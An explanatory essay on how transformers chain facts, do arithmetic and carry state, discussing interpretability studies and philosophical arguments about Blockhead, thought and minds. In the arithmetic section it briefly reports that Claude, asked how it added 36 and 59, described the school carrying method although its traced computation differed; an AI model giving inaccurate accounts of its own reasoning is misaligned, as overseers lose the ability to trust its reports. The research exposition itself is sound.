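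Tests of chained lookups also have to rule out shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" because her name and that country often occur in the same texts, without retrieving the year. They therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have occurred together in training. Even a model that doesn't use this shortcut may not work in separate steps. According to *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), it is unclear whether models take one step at a time or store the combined relation, such as "capital of the state containing", as a single association.

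Testing models on invented facts avoids both memorised answers and shortcuts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports experiments in which models including GPT-4o learned invented facts through further training. The models failed to combine two of these facts without writing out the steps, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. So knowing two facts isn't always enough to chain them, and how a model learned them seems to matter.

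In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models on questions that chain real facts, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They used a chain only if the model could answer every step as a separate question. The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models still correctly answered only 37% to 64% of questions that combined two memorized facts, and at most 12% of those that combined four. Detkov and colleagues note that a model can learn who has become president and fail to name the president's spouse, even though it has also learned whom that person married.

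The same three models did much better when the prompt supplied the facts, using invented names so that the models couldn't answer from memory. Although the prompt also contained 16 decoy chains, they correctly answered every two-fact question and at least 94% of three-fact questions. They again did poorly on the longest chains, which had six facts, and Kimi had the best score, 29%.

Fixed depth is a plausible explanation for the difference. Attention can search the prompt in every layer, but a fact stored in one feed-forward layer is available only when the computation reaches that layer. To answer the question about *Jaws*, the model must identify Steven Spielberg before it reaches the layers that store his year of birth, because it can't return to those layers later. This would fit earlier findings, summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), that models often retrieve the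 intermediate entity correctly but don't use it in higher layers.

Models also sometimes fail to chain facts given in a prompt. Detkov and colleagues also gave models random networks of 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two links from a given one. The three models named a direct neighbour correctly at least 99% of the time, but a point two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. This task may be harder because each point has about three neighbours, so the model must follow several branches and exclude points that are only one link away.

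Smaller models struggle even with the simplest chains. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test made up of seven short sentences. Three give people's years of birth, three state that someone was born in the same year as one of these people, and the last asks for a year. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about half the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were added to the prompt.

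### Running the same layers again

If a model reaches the intermediate step too late, running its layers more than once can help. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers again, so it can look up a fact in the second round even if it had already passed the layer that stores it in the first. But looping alone may not be enough. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, asked small models two-step questions whose intermediate entity had never occurred in a two-step training example. Standard and looped transformers answered almost none of them.

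Zhang and Chen then designed looped models that convert the intermediate entity back into a token embedding before the second round. Two of the three versions answered almost every question when trained to predict only the answers. Apparently, the result of the first lookup must be in a form that the second can use as a key. A model that writes out an intermediate answer makes this conversion automatically, because the word returns to the bottom layer as an ordinary token. When Zhang and Chen trained their models to predict every token, as developers train language models, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the models still remembered both facts.

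The most capable models can nevertheless do a lot in one pass. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning (called chain of thought, or CoT) first. GPT-5.5 had an even chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes, and the equivalent time for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Some of the questions only require recalling facts, so the figure is an imperfect measure of how well models chain steps.

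OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a much larger jump. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its limit on the same tests at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the model did too well for the tests to measure it precisely. It clearly improved on tasks that require successive steps, including chains of lookups. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that OpenAI used looping in part of the model.

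Greater depth alone probably doesn't explain the jump. According to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese article about the model, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that current frontier models, including Astra, still have no more than twice GPT-4's depth of computation. Looping may help Astra by giving it a second chance to retrieve stored facts, or Astra may have learned in training to use its layers better. Either way, a loop that runs a fixed number of times raises the number of successive steps the model can take but still leaves a limit.

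## How language models add numbers: heuristics, small tables and algorithms

Addition is a good test case because researchers could distinguish a full table, a set of rules of thumb and an algorithm by giving a model new sums and by damaging parts of it. A model that stored each sum separately would fail on sums missing from its training data, and damaging one entry would break only one sum. If it relied on rules of thumb, such as "an odd number plus an even number is odd", damaging one rule would make many sums less reliable. An algorithm would work as well on new sums as on old ones, and damaging one of its steps would break nearly all of them.

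### Adding angles on a clock

The clearest example of an algorithm comes from a very small transformer with only one block. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add the numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means that counting starts again at 0 after 112. So 55 + 71 is 13 instead of 126. The transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

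A clock face works the same way with 12 in place of 113. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. As angles measured clockwise from the top, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, and subtracting a full turn of 360 degrees leaves 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock.

The transformer's embedding table holds the sines and cosines of such angles, and the later layers combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:

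cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The angle for 9 has a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1, and the angle for 5 has a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5. The cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. The two angles add up to 420 degrees, which has the same sine and cosine as 60 degrees, so no step is needed to subtract the full turn.

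The transformer then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1. But on a clock with 113 hours, an answer that is wrong by one scores 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. The transformer uses five clocks, which widens the gap. When a number goes up by one, the hands of the five clocks move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places. If all five scores count equally, the right answer totals 5 and an answer that is one too high totals about −2.

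Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the computation. When they removed the five frequencies, the rates at which the hands turn, the transformer did no better than guessing. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance.

Earlier in its training, the same transformer had behaved like a table. It soon got every training sum right but still failed on the others, which it mastered only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delay "grokking". Nanda and colleagues found that the angle-adding circuit had formed gradually while the memorised sums were still in place. Their training method also shrank the parameters steadily towards zero, which eventually removed the memorised sums, and accuracy on new sums jumped as this happened. Without some pressure of this kind, the transformer went on memorising.

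The finished circuit still starts by looking up each number's row in the embedding table. But it computes all 12,769 sums from just 113 rows, and changing one number's row would affect all 225 sums that involve that number.

Networks don't always find this method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced different circuits for the same task. The method also extends beyond addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), transformers that learn modular multiplication turn it into addition with a modular version of logarithms, much as navigators did with printed log tables.

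### Carrying the one

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, traced a method closer to the one children learn at school. Their small transformers received each digit as a separate token and added numbers of five or more digits. The first digit of the answer is the hardest because the model writes from left to right. The sum 55555 + 44445 starts with a 1 only because a carry passes through all five columns. Carries this long occur in only 0.002% of five-digit sums. An earlier model with a single block got about 99% of sums right but failed when a carry had to travel far.

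A model with two blocks learned a shortcut for carrying. It sorts the columns by whether they produce a carry, pass one on or stop it, and combines these results before it writes the first digit. The model reached an accuracy of 99.9999%.

Quirke and colleagues think the model looks up the result for each column, so that the pair 6 and 7, for example, maps directly to "produces a carry". If so, it resembles the clerk with the 200-row table, whose algorithm also consisted of small lookups. The researchers also copied a trained addition model into a larger one and trained the larger model mostly on subtraction. In one such model, 40 of the 48 copied components were used in subtractions with positive answers.

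These transformers did only arithmetic, and their training included extra examples of rare carries. In a language model's training data, sums appear only occasionally, in text about other things, so the model may well learn a less tidy method.

### Rules of thumb for 226 − 68

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines four language models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) without giving them extra training in arithmetic. It describes Llama3-8B in most detail and reports similar results for the others. Llama3-8B treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't receive separate digits to add column by column.

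To find which components matter, the researchers ran the model on a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced one component's output with its output for a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If the answer changed, the component was important. The important components form a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward layers in the upper half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to do this.

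Nikankin and colleagues treated the neurons as keys and values, and plotted which problems activated each neuron and which answers' scores it raised. One neuron used in computing 226 − 68 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a number's remainder after division, to particular digits, or to two equal numbers.

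A few rules of this kind can pick out a single answer. Suppose that one neuron favours numbers from 150 to 180, another three-digit numbers that start with 1 and end with 8, and a third numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Of the 31 numbers in that range, only 158, 168 and 178 have the right digits, and of these only 158 has the right remainder. The model can answer correctly if 158 gets the highest total score, even if no single neuron favours it over every other number.

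Nikankin and colleagues call this method a "bag of heuristics". They classed 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as heuristics. Their test was fairly lenient, because a neuron passed if 60% of the problems that most strongly activated it fitted any one of many rules.

They got better evidence by switching neurons off. When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. We would expect this pattern if the model adds using heuristics. The model also seems unlikely to store a full table, because there are 90,601 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 300 and only 3,200 neurons.

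Llama3-8B's rules also covered the problems it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to these problems than to the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer a slightly smaller total boost.

In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics built up gradually during training. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the heuristics had replaced memorised sums, unlike the circuit for adding angles, which did. But they examined the model only after 23,000 training steps, when it could already do some arithmetic, so they could have missed an earlier phase of memorisation.

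### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B. They concluded that all three use an algorithm much like adding angles on a clock.

In these models, the vector for a number reflects its size and its position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Numbers with the same last digit share a position on the period-10 circle, and the period-2 circle separates odd numbers from even ones. Combining a line for size with a circle makes a helix, on which each number is one step higher and a little further round than the one before.

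To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum and inserted the vector for a number from another sum. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the other sum's answer by 8.3 points. When they inserted a reconstruction that kept only the number's place on the helix, which takes nine values to describe, the score still rose by 7.2 points. So the helix contains most of the information about a number that the model needs to add it.

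Attention heads in GPT-J then copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert this helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model builds the new helix with the trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that step. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that their algorithm may be only one of several methods that a model uses at once.

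### Do the two accounts conflict?

For single neurons, the two accounts are often two descriptions of the same thing. A neuron that is active whenever the answer ends in 8 can be described as a heuristic or as responding to a position on the circle with a period of 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism. Their account also covers operations that the helix explains less well. When GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, reconstructing the number from the helix worked less well than reconstructing it from a general statistical summary of the same size.

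The accounts differ on how the neurons work together. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron independently adds support for some answers. In the clock algorithm, the neurons jointly build a representation of the sum, which later layers use.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this kind of joint work in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of layer 18's contribution to addition comes from just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Switching them off lowered accuracy from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead lowered it only to 86%.

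The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each circle. We can picture each neuron as adding an arrow to its group's circle, with a length that depends on how active the neuron is. When the model computes the time four hours after 18:00, the arrows on the circle with a period of 5 add up to one that points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Individual arrows can point elsewhere and only their sum gives the group's result, so the neurons are hard to describe as a collection of unrelated rules.

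Llama's feed-forward layers may make such sums easier, because each neuron has two keys and multiplies the two matches. The trigonometric identities also multiply a term for one number by a term for the other. Most of the 28 neurons use one key for the starting time and the other for the number of hours to add. For example, one neuron responds strongly when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5.

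However, damaging one group of neurons has only a limited effect, as we would expect if the model had lost one rule of thumb. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons for odd and even numbers, the model still favoured answers close to the right one, but it gave more probability to nearby numbers that were odd when the answer was even, or even when it was odd. So the model seems to combine several partial results, each of which it computes properly.

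### Looking up the last digits of 36 + 59

The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin also traced how it adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, using features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other works out the last digit exactly, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 to activate a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths give the right answer, 95, because it is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

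This method has no separate step for carrying, because the estimate supplies the tens digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it instead described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

The researchers call the features for pairs of last digits "lookup table" features and conclude that the model has memorised the addition table for single digits. Each feature corresponds to a cell in that table. But their method splits a model's computation into separate features, which might look like cells even if the model represented the digits as points on a circle.

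The model also uses these features outside ordinary sums. The one for 6 and 9 was active in a list of astronomical measurements, where each session lasted about 39 minutes and the latest had started 6 minutes past the hour, so the model had to predict an end time of 45 minutes past. The feature was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

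A sum can also be an intermediate step. Given (4 + 5) × 3, the model used its features for 4 + 5 while computing the answer, 27. The model can use the same small table whenever it needs to add two digits.

### Six months after August

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, explains how Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It doesn't go halfway round a circle of months, although language models represent the months as a circle. It uses the same neurons in layer 18 for ordinary sums and for questions about weekdays and hours.

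Feucht and colleagues showed that a language model can use ordinary addition to answer a question about months. They took the model's internal result from "six months after August" and inserted it into an ordinary addition problem, and the model tended to answer 14, which is 6 plus 8 (August is the eighth month). If the model had been counting round a circle of 12 months, it would have represented 3 and 15 in the same way, since both lead to March, but it gave different numbers for them after the transfer.

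The model gets some questions wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October. For the questions it answered wrongly, the transfer still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to turn the sum into a month.

That last conversion may be closer to a table than the addition is, though Feucht and colleagues didn't examine how the model makes it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of the time over all sums up to 96. An exact rule for subtracting twelves would work as well for 30 as for 14, whereas a memorised list of numbers and months would fail on numbers it didn't include. But an imprecise calculation could produce similar errors. Further training on these questions made the circles with periods of 2, 5 and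 10 sharper, so the model improved the number system it already had.

The account of the addition is also incomplete. Feucht and colleagues could change the model's answer by moving its position on the circles, but only after enlarging the circles to ten times their natural size. The model may therefore represent part of the sum in some other form.

### Does arithmetic use the same weights as memorised text?

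If language models had memorised their sums, removing the weights that they use to recite text should damage their arithmetic as well. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried removing such weights from OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. To find them, they looked for directions in the weights along which a small change hardly affects the model's errors, averaged over many texts. A direction that helps with only one memorised passage has little effect on this average, whereas changing a general mechanism usually affects it because many texts rely on that mechanism.

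Merullo and colleagues removed the least important directions, by this measure, from the feed-forward layers in three blocks. The edited model kept very different shares of its original scores on different tasks:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Finding facts in a supplied text | 93–99% |
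| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model used the same words as the original in its reasoning and correctly found 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse. It then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may have memorised sums, or exact calculation may need directions that few other tasks use. The 28 neurons in Llama show that the second explanation is possible, since an algorithm that occupies 0.2% of a layer could be just as vulnerable as a memorised passage. The model also kept about two-thirds of its mathematics performance while losing nearly all of its ability to recite memorised passages, which counts against the idea that it simply recites sums. But the mathematics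 tests involve more than addition, so they don't show how much of the model's ability to add survived.

### Heuristics and understanding

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic with "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", though they also describe the heuristics as memorised rules. Both descriptions are reasonable. The model has stored the rule that favours answers from 150 to 180, but that rule applies to thousands of subtractions and doesn't determine the answer to any of them. A collection of such rules is therefore unlike a lookup table in most ways, and it is also less reliable than an algorithm. Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications, and nothing in the method guarantees a correct answer.

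Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask what such findings imply about understanding, and reject the view that language models are real-world approximations of Blockhead. Like many philosophers, they think that understanding means grasping connections, and they distinguish three kinds. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "San Francisco's most famous landmark". It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects such concepts into facts, or tracks a changing situation, as the Othello model does with the board. Principled understanding, the highest kind, requires a rule that unifies many facts.

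Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is the transformer that adds modulo 113. It first memorised a collection of sums, then learned a compact procedure that produces all of them. They rank rules based on shallow correlations much lower, among mechanisms that involve no understanding. The arithmetic heuristics seem to belong between the two. A rule about remainders holds for every number, so it is more than a correlation, but it only partly determines the answer to a sum.

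Simple and sophisticated mechanisms exist side by side in the same language model. Beckmann and Queloz would therefore ask which ones handle a particular task, and they think it is a mistake to ask how much models understand in general. Claude uses both a rough estimate and a memorised fact about digits even to compute a single sum.

One might object that a pocket calculator also adds by a compact procedure, and few people would credit it with understanding. One could reply that the transformer learned its procedure, whereas engineers designed the calculator's. But Block holds that a machine's origin makes no difference to whether it is intelligent, so anyone who agrees with him can't use this reply.

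A better answer is that the calculator's procedure isn't connected to anything else it represents. The same is true of a transformer that only adds modulo 113. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, uses the same addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours, and Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same sum of two digits in citations and astronomical records. If understanding means grasping connections, these language models' untidy arithmetic is better evidence of understanding than the small transformer's flawless circuit.

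## Recomputing from the whole conversation at every step

Blockhead and a transformer depend on the past in the same way. If x is the text of the conversation so far, then:

Blockhead's next reply = T(x)

the transformer's probabilities for the next token = F(x)

T is the table, and F is a computation fixed by training. Either machine may then choose at random among several options, but the text is the only record of that choice. We could switch off either machine after every output and send the transcript to an identical machine, and the conversation would continue unaffected.

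For this reason, *Position* (2025) calls language models stateless. They have no access to earlier commitments unless someone puts these back into the context. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes a design with an extra vector, absent from ordinary transformers, that the model updates as it runs. Through this vector, information no longer in the context can still affect later predictions.

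### What the KV cache stores

In practice, the software doesn't rerun the whole text for every new token. Suppose that a model has just added "fish" to "Thanks for all the". At the fifth position, an attention head computes:

o₅ = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃ + α₄v₄ + α₅v₅

Each v is one position's value, and each α is the weight on it. As *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains, the head needs the keys and values of all five positions, but only the newest query. It computed the keys and values of the first four positions in earlier steps, so the software keeps them in memory, in a store called the KV cache.

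The stored numbers stay correct because each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions, so adding a word doesn't change the numbers for the words before it. In *What do Language Models Model?*, the philosopher Klein (2025) calls this property substring invariance and thinks it holds only approximately in many models, because later positions still receive a tiny weight. But *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves it is exact if the software sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, since the softmax then gives them a weight of zero.

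For a text of 1,000 tokens, the cache reduces the number of comparisons each head makes between queries and keys to compute the next token from about 500,000 to about 1,000. Deleting the cache and rebuilding it from the text would not change the model's predictions, apart from rounding errors. This holds only for the standard kind of cache. *KV-LTM* (2026) distinguishes it from methods that join caches from separately processed texts, which approximate or change the computation.

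### An argument from missing inner states

The resemblance to Blockhead suggests an argument that transformers don't think:

1. A thinker has inner states that persist and shape its later thoughts.
2. A transformer keeps only the transcript from one step to the next.
3. So a transformer lacks something that thinking requires, as Blockhead does.

The second premise is true in the sense that a transformer needs only the transcript to continue. But a transformer does not go straight from the conversation to a stored reply, as Blockhead does. To compute its next token, it has to use vectors for all the earlier positions, whether it reads their keys and values from a cache or recomputes them.

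In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) estimate that when Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, its attention layers draw on 64,000 connections to earlier positions (8 heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers. They say these connections are far richer than a transcript could preserve. The connections are richer because they contain results the model has already computed. The model can rebuild them from the text and its parameters, so they contain no information that those two together lack.

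A pupil who multiplies 347 by 28 on paper is in a similar position. The partial products follow from the question but aren't stated in it. If the pupil erased them and recalculated them before writing each digit of the answer, the pupil would be multiplying slowly, but still not looking the answer up.

### A rhyme planned in advance

The best evidence that later steps use such results comes from an experiment with rhyming poetry. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it for a second line that rhymed. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

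To test whether these features mattered, the researchers suppressed them and activated a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the model's prediction for the last word, but only when they did it at the line break. Later steps must therefore have used what the model had computed at the line break, which only attention could carry forward to them. Beckmann and Butlin compare the "rabbit" feature to an intention, because it forms before the action, guides it and helps cause it.

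The model may not always plan in this way, since Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of more than ten sizes on rhyming couplets. In all three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the vector at the line break, and this information was clearer in larger models. But when they replaced internal vectors to see which ones affected the rhyme, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. The other models continued to use information from the word they had to rhyme with. A vector can therefore contain information about a future word without the model using it as a plan.

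Models may also plan only a short way ahead. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) examined two models as they generated random samples. The models' internal vectors predicted upcoming tokens, but much less well for tokens further ahead.

A guessing game tests whether a model can keep a choice hidden for longer. Suppose a model has agreed to think of a number from 1 to 10, and we ask in ten separate copies of the conversation whether the number is 1, 2, and so on. If the model has chosen a number, its probabilities of answering "yes" should add up to 1 across the copies. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a test like this and concludes that language models fail to maintain hidden values. The architecture would still allow a model to compute a number at an early position and read it from every later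 one, much as Claude did with "rabbit".

### A table with a memory

If persistent inner states were what separated thinkers from tables, we could improve Blockhead by giving it one. In the tree version, let the machine keep a marker at the branch it has reached and throw the transcript away. Its table now has four columns:

| Current branch | Judge's remark | Reply | Next branch |
|---|---|---|---|
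| 51 | "It's sunny today." | "The forecast said rain." | 207 |
| 207 | "I was lying." | "Then I've passed the first part of the test." | 884 |

The marker is an inner state that persists and shapes every later reply. But the machine gives the same replies as before and still finds each of them in a table, so anyone who denied that Blockhead thinks would still deny it. The machine is therefore a lookup table whether or not it keeps a state between replies.

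Transformers can be redescribed in the same way. *Position* calls language models stateless, but *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* argues that the KV cache meets the classical definition of an internal state, since it summarizes everything in the past that matters for the future. Both descriptions fit, because the model makes the same predictions with or without the cache. An argument about thinking would therefore be fragile if its conclusion depended on whether the cache was on.

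*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) makes a more elaborate argument, about consciousness instead of thought. A lookup table could give the same outputs as any language model. If a theory says the model is conscious and the table isn't, Hoel counts it as falsified, because our evidence about consciousness in such systems comes from their behaviour, which is identical. If the theory says both are conscious, it merely restates the behaviour and can't be tested. Hoel thinks people may escape this dilemma because they learn continually, so no fixed table can stand in for them. A table could take the whole past as an extra input, but people don't need the entire conversation repeated to them before each remark. A language model does, so a table that takes the same input can replace it exactly.

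If someone applies the first half of this dilemma to intelligence, it conflicts with Block's psychologism, which holds that we must examine internal processing as well as behaviour. Hoel's contrast with people also depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. A chat service that stores the transcript receives only the user's latest remark, and it can answer the same remark differently on different occasions, but so can Blockhead with its marker. Hoel could fairly reply that storing text is a poor sort of learning, but then the kind of change matters, not just whether anything persists.

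### What persists through a conversation?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2025) instead concludes from the lack of persistence that users are under an illusion when they feel they are talking to one companion throughout a conversation, because each step is a separate event. Data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might process successive steps, and only "a textual record of the conversation history" continues from one to the next. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, read Birch as allowing that a single forward pass could in principle have momentary mental states. If so, Birch's view doesn't imply that a transformer is like Blockhead, which, according to Block, lacks even momentary thoughts.

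Beckmann and Butlin reply that more than the text carries over. When a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually rebuilds the KV cache from the transcript. If it runs the same model, it recreates almost exactly the same vectors, including any that encode a plan to end a line with "rabbit". They leave open whether this is one mind whose states the servers periodically reconstruct, or a series of minds that each begin by repeating the previous one's history.

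A change of model is different, because one model can't use another's keys and values. If a second model took over after "His hunger", it might continue with "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation would contain two minds, if it contained any. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers instead links the thing we talk to with the conversation's thread of memory. Beckmann and Butlin take this to mean that the thing we talk to could survive a change of model.

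Keeling and Street locate the mind in the conversation. They draw on Daniel Dennett's view that a system has mental states if attributing them to it lets us predict its behavior more efficiently than any lower-level description would. On this view, a character such as a chatbot's assistant could persist even if several models took turns producing its words, because the pattern that lets us predict it runs through the whole conversation.

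Keeling and Street try to keep this standard from being too generous. Suppose a player in a game of Dungeons & Dragons speaks as a ruthless queen. We could predict the game by attributing beliefs to the queen, but the players' own minds explain it better, so the queen has no mind. Keeling and Street could say the same about Blockhead, whose programmers thought of every reply. But Block also imagines the machine arising by cosmic accident, without programmers. The easiest way to predict its replies would still be to attribute Aunt Bertha's beliefs to it, so by their standard it seems to have a mind. Anyone who agrees with Block about Blockhead needs a defence based on internal processing, such as Beckmann and Butlin's.

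### Tracking a switch without updating a state

Some tasks seem to demand a state that changes step by step. Suppose that a light is off, and each input either presses its switch or leaves it alone:

| Input | press | leave | press | press | leave | leave | press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Light | on | on | off | on | on | on | off |

The obvious method is to remember whether the light is on and update that after every press. Computer scientists call a device that works this way a finite automaton. It has a fixed set of states, and its current state and the next input determine its next state. It takes 100 steps, one after another, to process 100 inputs.

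*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a transformer can do this in a single layer. Let each press have the value 1 and each "leave" the value 0. At the fourth position, an attention head that weights the first four positions equally returns their average, 3/4. Multiplying by the position number, 4, gives the number of presses, 3. The feed-forward layer then only has to determine that 3 is odd, so the light is on. Every position can do this at the same time, without using the light's previous state.

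If the light had separate "on" and "off" buttons, a head could instead find the most recent press and ignore everything before it. Liu and colleagues use a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes to show that a large class of automata can be built from counters and resettable memories like these. For any automaton in this class, a fixed number of layers is enough, however long the input. Harder cases include tracking the order of five cups while someone keeps rearranging them. A transformer can combine neighbouring rearrangements into single ones, then combine the results, as with the carries in a long sum. The number of layers it needs then grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

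Training can find such shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers, with up to 16 layers, to track 19 automata through sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, including the five cups, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences. Each model trained on at most a million sequences. Even with only two possible inputs, there are about 10³⁰ sequences of this length, so the models can't have memorised the answers.

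The shortcuts were fragile, however. A model that tracked the switch well began to fail when presses were much more or less common than in training, or when the sequences were longer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the feed-forward layer had memorised which counts are odd, and so failed on counts that were rare in training. If so, part of the model was a small table with an entry for each count, although the model as a whole did not look up sequences in a table.

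Liu and colleagues solved this problem by training transformers to write out the state after each input and to favour recent tokens. These models remained perfectly accurate on longer sequences. At each step, such a model can read the last state it wrote, apply the next input and write the result. It still keeps only the transcript, but the transcript now includes the states it has written. The reasoning that current models write before they answer can serve the same purpose, and it lets them take more successive steps than one forward pass allows.

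Once a transformer has written "on", it can continue the same way no matter which sequence of presses led to it, whereas Blockhead would still need a separate branch for each sequence.

### Do language models model people or texts?

Klein uses these shortcuts to argue that language models are models of the texts they learned from, not of the human abilities that produced those texts. Klein starts from the common view in cognitive science that people process language using structures richer than a sequence of words, such as a tree showing which words belong together. Building such a tree often requires going back to earlier words. "Fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" and a noun in "To fish, you are a giant", but a reader can tell which only from the later words. Because of substring invariance, a transformer that reads from left to right has the same vector at "fish" in both sentences.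 Klein concludes that transformers probably represent text only as a sequence.

Shortcut automata then explain how a transformer could write so well without trees. Some automaton could produce texts like those in the training data, moving to a new state with each word. A transformer could learn to compute that automaton's states in parallel, and the automaton wouldn't have to resemble a human speaker. Klein doesn't mean to belittle language models, since people also write a good deal by varying familiar texts, such as routine university emails about late deliveries.

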